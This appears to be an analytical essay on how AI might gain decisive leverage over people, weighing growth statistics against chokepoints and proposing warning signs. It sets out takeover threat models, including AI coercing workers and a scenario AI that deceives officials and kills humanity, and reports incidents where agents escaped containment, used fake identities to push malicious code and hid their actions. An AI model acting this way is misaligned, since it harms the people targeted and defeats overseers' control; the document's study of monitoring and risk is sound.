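AI's share of output depends partly on its price. At adequacy, AI might account for 2% of this industry's output if many suppliers compete, or 30% if one supplier can charge what it likes. Losing the AI would cut output by 60% in both cases.

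The removal test is therefore much closer to a measure of leverage. Output without AI shows how well people could manage if they refused an AI's demands, and output without people shows how well the AI could manage if people stopped working. But the test leaves out timing, which decided the freight standoff. A farm without workers might have enough stored food to last until the next harvest, whereas a data center without electricity stops almost immediately.

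Adequacy in chip making would not make AI self-sufficient either. Suppose AI systems run on 10 million chips and a fifth of them wear out each year. Replacing those would take 2 million new chips a year. If the factories could make only 100,000 a year without people, the AI population would shrink.

It may be hard to tell when an industry reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its work to AI systems that could barely do it. Cotra thought it just possible that AI research had already passed this point, and otherwise expected it to do so within a couple of years. She guessed that parity in AI research would follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The production of AI, from mines and power plants to chip factories, would reach these stages later, mainly because it takes time to build robots and install AI in enough places.

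If she is right about the order, there will be a period when AI is far better than people at research but still needs them to keep the power on. She and Lee disagree mainly about whether that period will last a few years or several decades.

### Getting people to do the work

Cotra notes that misaligned AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that superintelligent systems would at first pay millions of people to work in their factories. The workers would need no training, because the AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

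Such coaching would also make workers easier to replace. A power company can't easily fire its experienced engineers today, which gives them some leverage. If an AI could guide anyone with a phone through the same repairs, a strike would work only if almost nobody was willing to take the strikers' jobs.

AI's leverage depends heavily on how many workers it needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If robots reduced this to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low without humanlike robots, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and someone else has to climb a particular telephone pole. But he thinks AI could run a whole society by directing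 people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

Paying people limits what an AI can threaten to do. Wages are worth something only if workers can spend them, so an AI that shut down the payment system or emptied the shops would have trouble paying anyone. It would do better to command a working economy than to deny people the use of it. If it coerced workers instead, it would need armed people or armed machines to watch them and punish sabotage.

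Still, rulers can depend on people without having to obey them, as plantation owners depended on enslaved people for generations. Owners sometimes lost control, most famously in Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people revolted in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for essential physical work.

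*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may still have the right to overrule it, something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. On this account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. By this standard, an AI that needs a million electricians is already in control if the electricians can't organize and nobody else can act for them.

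### The cost of switching AI off

People can also lose the use of their chokepoints because using them becomes too harmful. In an essay for MIRI on how people will willingly hand over critical systems, Sabien argues that unplugging each new AI system will do more harm than unplugging the last. He compares AI with electricity in 1931, when the expected harm stopped a plan to honor Thomas Edison with a two-minute national blackout. Sabien thinks people may already depend on AI as much as Americans then depended on electric power.

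A longer interruption can be deadly and expensive. The 2003 blackout in New York and much of the northeastern United States and Canada lasted 29 hours, affected about 50 million people and caused as many as 90 deaths. Sabien puts the deaths from the 2021 Texas power failure at about 700, though the state's official count was 246. Each blackout also cost many billions of dollars. A leader who wanted to switch off AI might have to accept similar losses.

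Sabien also imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI and then saves 200. The old methods would have seemed acceptable the year before, but going back to them now would mean letting 100 more people die every week.

But Sabien also mentions that AI has made it easier to switch software, which partly undermines his argument. If the hospital could replace a suspicious system with a rival product within days, turning it off would cause little disruption. Turning it off would be very disruptive only if no trustworthy replacement existed, for example because every good system shared the same flaw, as Christiano fears, or because nobody knew which systems to trust.

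### Two cases of human control in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The company thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. Access began to return on July 1, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

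One department cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users in an evening, without waiting for public agreement or for other countries. This is good evidence that governments are not bound to argue until it is too late.

It was also an easy case, because few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been public, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The order applied to a company with a known address and a legal department, and neither model tried to prevent its own withdrawal. Anthropic's American staff could still use the models inside the company. Even so, there was pressure to end the ban quickly. Rozenshtein notes that the government had its own reason to settle the dispute, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

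The second case is a technical system for stopping AI. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes software that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models' output also stops if the software fails, which is sensible because an AI that disabled the software would stop its own output.

The 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to act. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training environment meant to contain it and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A faster switch would save little time if most of the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The system covers OpenAI's own research computers, so it also could not stop a copy that had already moved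 somewhere else.

### Losing control before AI stops needing people

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, people lose control of AI about two years before it stops needing them. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a superintelligent system called Agent-5 that secretly pursues its own goals.

| Date in the scenario | What people can still do | What the AI needs from people |
|---|---|---|
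| December 2027 | Probably "pull the plug" if they try | Almost all physical work |
| 2028 | Approve major decisions, almost always as the AI advises | Workers to build factories under its direction |
| Late 2029 | Keep their job titles, with no real power | A few specialized goods |
| Mid-2030 | Nothing, because the AI kills them | Nothing |

Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in December 2027 but considers it too risky, because people could still switch it off. Instead it relies on ordinary politics, giving officials excellent advice and trading favors. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior figures in the US government. AI 2027 calls that December probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

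So the AI never has to win a standoff like the one over freight. For months or years, people can still cut its power, but those with the authority to do so no longer want to. In the summary of AI 2027, the AI has captured the government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely. The robot economy grows only after that, reaching a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. World output is already rising fast in December 2027, but AI transforms most of the economy later.

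A scenario can show that this order of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. According to a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The story also depends on nearly everyone in power trusting the same system, even though researchers at OpenBrain have already caught its predecessor, Agent-4, lying to them.

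A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to less capable models, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. Because AI still depends on people for almost everything at that point, people have enough time to build a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

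## What warning each view predicts

The output-first and chokepoint views disagree about which warning signs must come first, and people already measure some of these signs. In the darker ending of AI 2027, most of the robots arrive after people have lost their last good chance of keeping control, so someone watching only for robots would notice the danger too late, though growth figures would give some warning.

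### Signs on the output-first view

If AI has to do most of the world's work before it can overpower people, four changes should show up beforehand.

1. Output should grow faster, because companies can add AI workers much faster than the human population grows.
2. Labor's share of income should fall, because firms would spend money on AI that they now spend on wages.
3. AI should bring in trillions of dollars a year. Half of world output is about $60 trillion.
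4. Robots should be common, because farms, building sites and hospitals need physical work.

These warning signs need not all appear together. If AI replaced workers one for one over 30 years, growth might stay normal while labor's share fell. If competition made AI services very cheap, revenue could stay small while AI did much of the work.

The amount of warning depends on how fast AI spreads. In the simple case of perfect substitution, if AI output triples every year, economic growth reaches 7% when AI produces a tenth of all output, two years before it produces half. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, AI's share rises from 1% to 9% in the first year and to 50% in the second, while economic growth jumps from about 9% to more than 80%. People would then have only a year between the first unusual growth figure and AI producing half of all output.

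### Signs on the chokepoint view

On the chokepoint view, all four economic signs could be missing when AI gains decisive leverage. The signs to look for are narrower:

- **Permissions.** Grid operators, banks and armies let AI act without a person's approval.
- **Suppliers.** A few companies' models run many of these systems, so that one flaw could affect them all.
- **Incidents.** AI systems attempt things that nobody authorized, and they fail or do little damage.
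- **Skills.** AI suddenly gets much better at something that would help it seize a system, such as hacking or persuasion.

Permissions and suppliers show how much a misaligned AI could reach, but both could stay at a dangerous level for years without anything going wrong. Incidents are evidence about what AI systems will do when they have the opportunity.

Someone who holds the output-first view can also expect every one of these narrow signs, since AI that spreads through the economy will also spread through banks and power companies. So the signs do little to settle which view is right. The two views differ mainly over whether ordinary growth figures are a reason to feel safe.

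### Economic readings in late 2026

The IMF's forecast of 3.1% world growth for 2026 is unremarkable. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated how different the economy of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, would be without the boom in data centers. Using a model that the Federal Reserve's staff rely on for forecasting, he found that the buildout had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or by 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are differences in the level of GDP that have built up since mid-2024, so the effect on growth in any one year is smaller.

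The effect on GDP is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centers and the computers inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Furman estimates that the part above the earlier trend is 1.3% of GDP, and about 1 percentage point of that goes to imports, which add nothing to GDP.

Furman's estimate covers spending on building AI, not the work AI does. He left productivity gains out of the simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't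 cover models released in the second half of the year.

AI revenue is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, or about 0.04% of world output, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If all AI developers together earned five times as much as OpenAI, their revenue would be only about 0.2% of world output.

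Robots are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers worldwide, and most of them repeat a fixed set of movements. Factories installed about 45,000 a month that year, compared with a million a month at the end of 2028 in AI 2027's scenario. American companies are not rushing to build factories that could make more. Furman reports that spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell by 22% over the past year, though a robot boom might well start in China.

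Labor's share of income is the hardest of the four to interpret. In the United States it has declined gradually since about 2000, long before AI could have caused the decline, so another small fall would be weak evidence, but a drop of 10 percentage points within a few years would be much stronger.

None of these readings looks like a world that AI is about to run. On the output-first view, that is good news.

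### Why more code has not meant much more software

AI may be doing a lot even though its economic effects are small. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared software developers who used AI tools with developers who did not. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More programs reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match, so the extra coding may have produced hardly any more software that people wanted.

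The main obstacle seems to be human review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of code changes.

AI could become dangerous before it shows up in growth figures, partly because the obstacles that limit its economic effect may not limit the harm it can do. A company that wants to sell a program needs reviewers, testers and customers, but an AI that writes code to break into a network needs none of them.

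But human review also protects people. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to remove some of the bottlenecks. If companies remove them by letting AI approve its own code, software releases should speed up just as people stop checking what goes into them. An economic sign and a narrow sign would then appear together.

### The limits of growth data

GDP measures what people pay for, which is a poor guide to what AI does. A free answer from a chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP, even if it replaces an hour with an accountant. But spending on a new data center counts as investment once construction starts, whether or not the models it runs ever do anything useful.

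Growth also depends on many things besides AI. Furman notes that the US economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, so extra data center spending tends to raise interest rates and reduce other spending, such as on housing. If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, his model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year. AI could keep getting more capable during such a slowdown, and anyone relying on growth figures would think the danger was receding.

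Kokotajlo writes that using economic growth to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn, because both use a delayed effect to forecast its cause. In one of his scenarios, companies are still rolling out robots and driverless cars from several years earlier when AI research suddenly speeds up. World economic growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between, so people watching the growth figures get no useful warning.

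Even a clear and timely acceleration in economic growth might not worry anyone. If growth rose from 3% to 7%, tax revenue would rise, government debts would be easier to pay, and voters would probably reward whoever was in office. The American economy grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000, and few people thought this was a sign of danger. Officials who wanted to slow AI down would be asking the public to give up the best economy of their lives. This is a particular problem for the output-first view, which relies on faster growth as its warning.

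### How much ordinary growth should reassure people

A made-up example shows how far the two views differ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will gain decisive leverage within two years, then sees from the statistics that growth has not accelerated. If AI will not gain such leverage, the chance of seeing ordinary growth is 95%. If it will, the chance is 10% on the output-first view and 80% on the chokepoint view.

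In 1,000 possible worlds that fit these numbers, AI is about to gain leverage in 100 (the dangerous worlds) and not in the other 900 (the safe ones). Growth is ordinary in 855 of the safe worlds. On the output-first view, growth is also ordinary in 10 of the dangerous worlds, so a world with ordinary growth has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1%. On the chokepoint view, growth is ordinary in 80 of the dangerous worlds, so the chance is 80 in 935, or about 9%.

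| Illustrative numbers | Output-first view | Chokepoint view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leverage before looking at growth | 10% | 10% |
| Chance after seeing ordinary growth | 1% | 9% |
| Chance after seeing growth accelerate | 67% | 31% |

The same statistics lower the estimated risk by nearly nine-tenths on the output-share view but barely change it on the chokepoint view. Someone who gave each view a 50% chance of being right would estimate the risk at 5%, with eight-ninths of it coming from the chokepoint view. Ordinary growth therefore shouldn't much reassure someone who is unsure which view is right.

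The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 10% on the output-first view and 46% on the chokepoint view.

The 10% figure for ordinary growth on the output-first view is the most doubtful number in the example. It is right only if growth will almost always have sped up by two years before AI gains leverage. At that point, growth is just reaching 7% if AI output triples every year, and is still normal if AI output grows tenfold every year. If the chance of seeing ordinary growth is 50% rather than 10%, the final risk on the output-first view rises from about 1% to between 5 and 6%. The output-first view is therefore less reassuring the faster companies can put AI to work.

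### Permissions, suppliers and skills in late 2026

Nobody seems to publish a regular count of the critical systems in which AI can act without approval. The Bank of England provided one of the few pieces of evidence in March 2026, when it found that financial firms made little use of advanced AI for core decisions, but this covers only one industry in one country. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that agents may work in critical national infrastructure and financial services, and that greater access means greater potential harm. That is a reason to count the permissions agents have, but the primer doesn't estimate how many there are.

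The concentration of suppliers is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues write that a handful of companies dominate the development of leading models in the United States. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The figure was similar for businesses in another data set. Open-source models have recently gained ground on platforms that serve heavy users. If that continues, fewer organizations will depend on any one company, but no company will be able to switch off a downloaded model that misbehaves.

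Relevant skills have improved sharply. The clearest jump so far is in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known security flaws, which is about seven months ahead of the trend. Carollo and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same chips could run roughly three times as many copies of an equally capable model after one year and nine times as many after two. An AI that had gained access to a fixed set of computers could therefore run many more copies of itself without any new data centers.

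### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The best-documented incident took place during one of AISI's own tests, a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left the agents connected to the real internet and turned off some safety filters to measure what the models could do. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

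AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, which Christiano cited in his Toronto lecture, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It researched the developers, invented identities and sent emails urging them to approve the code. New Vision's *Anthropic AI used fake identities to target real people in UK test* (2026) reports that the person in charge of the software refused. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that after people spotted the attempt, the model tried to hide what it had done and carried on under a new false name. AISI found no evidence of real-world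 harm and said its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior.

This was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. A successful one can give access to thousands of organizations at once, so it is a plausible first step towards a chokepoint. But Mythos 5 was trying to finish its exercise, and there is no sign that it was seeking power over anyone. An ordinary human review stopped the code, and the same step limits how much software companies get from AI.

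Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a safe environment to test a natural defense of the model, that it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model in the replays that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

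Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results with other companies' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Organizations therefore have less reason to expect that buying from several suppliers will protect them, because the models may share the same fault.

The public list of incidents is probably incomplete. In the same summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and three others, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. ABC News reports that none of the organizations Anthropic's models broke into had noticed, so the public learned of those cases only because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

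*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Fewer incidents could be good or bad news

Failed attempts like the one in July can warn people early and publicly, which is an advantage over growth figures. But this advantage may not last if, as Christiano fears, AI systems learn to avoid only the misbehavior that people would catch. Incidents would then become rarer, just as they would if the systems had learned to behave well.

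AISI's replays contain a possible example. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, but they may also have become better at recognizing when someone is watching, in which case the lower rate is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the person who still estimates a 9% risk after looking at growth then sees a year pass without an incident. If such a year has a 40% chance when no danger is coming but only a 5% chance when it is, the estimate falls to about 1%. If dangerous systems have learned to wait, a quiet year might be equally likely either way, and the estimate stays at 9%.

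Christiano was more optimistic in 2023 about evidence from laboratories. He thought that if the danger was real, researchers could very probably produce fairly compelling demonstrations of it in advance. He was less confident that people would act on them. He imagined a chatbot that threatens to kill a user's family and predicted, though he hoped to be wrong, that nobody would give up language models as a result.

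He also worried that even if AI took over an entire country and people won it back, training later systems on the incident as an example of what not to do might teach them that a takeover has to be bigger to succeed. He would have been surprised by anything so dramatic, but the argument also applies to smaller incidents. An incident is most useful as a warning if developers keep it as evidence about the method that produced the model, instead of just training the behavior away.

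Instead of growth, Kokotajlo watches a broader set of conditions: whether there are small failures that people can learn from, whether the leading AI systems differ from one another, whether many people are alarmed about the risk, whether several projects are close to the lead, and whether the world is changing in strange and rapid ways. These conditions mostly indicate how well people could respond to a crisis and are less useful for predicting how soon one would come.

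### Company valuations as an indicator

Kokotajlo also calls the market value of AI companies "a significantly better proxy" than world output, though he offers this as an idea that someone should explore. Its main advantage is that share prices can rise long before AI changes the economy, because investors pay today for profits they expect in ten years.

AI already looks very important by this measure. Someone watching share prices would have noticed it years earlier than they would have from GDP. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

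But a share price reflects the profits that owners expect to keep, and an AI takeover would leave them with nothing. Suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion if AI is a modest success and $10 trillion if it transforms the economy while people stay in control. If investors put the chances at 80% and 20%, the company is worth $2.8 trillion. If they then come to see a 30% chance of a takeover, with the chance of modest success down to 50%, the company's value falls to $2.5 trillion. The risk of a takeover has risen from zero to 30%, but the share price has fallen by only about 11%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary decline in technology stocks.

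Share prices also swing for reasons largely unrelated to AI's capabilities. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of internet users kept growing. And share prices can't reflect a model that a company keeps secret, which is among the more worrying possibilities on the chokepoint view.

So valuations are best seen as an early version of the warning signs that the output-first view predicts. They show that investors expect AI to earn a great deal of money, but not whether it could get control of a payment system next year.

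### Tracking what AI has permission to do

Stix and colleagues propose directly monitoring what AI systems have access to. For each system, they would ask what it is for and where it runs (its deployment context), what it has the means to affect, and what it may do without approval. Operators would first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research. They would then check whether a failure there could spread to other systems, and give the AI only the permissions it needs for its task.

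The aim is to notice what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI has enough access and ability to cause a disaster, or could get that access by itself.

Permissions are the proposed sign closest to what matters on the chokepoint view. If a grid operator let AI run its control rooms, GDP and the AI company's share price would hardly change, but the operator's entry in a register of permissions would change on the first day. If regulators collected these entries from every operator, they could also see that ten of them had given the same model the same powers, which no single operator could know. Cotra's tests of adequacy and parity would also be useful, because they measure how well each side could cope without the other, but they would need experiments that few companies would want to run.

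A register would still miss access that an AI takes without permission, as the agents did in July. Stix and colleagues also warn that a capable system might persuade badly informed users to give it more permissions, which would then look proper in the register. Requiring a person to approve each action can provide very little oversight if that person approves a thousand a day.

Existing rules are mostly about incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires leading AI developers to report safety incidents, including loss of control. Stix and colleagues suggest grading such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, using economic cost as a stand-in for both. Their lowest grade, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. The July attempt would probably rank at or below that grade, since it cost almost nothing.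 A grade based on cost would not reflect how close the model came to getting its code into the project, so near misses would need a separate entry.

Collecting this information would also create a risk, because a complete list of which power companies and banks rely on which models would be very useful to an attacker, human or AI. Governments might have to keep the details offline and publish only totals, such as the number of large grid operators that let AI switch lines without approval.
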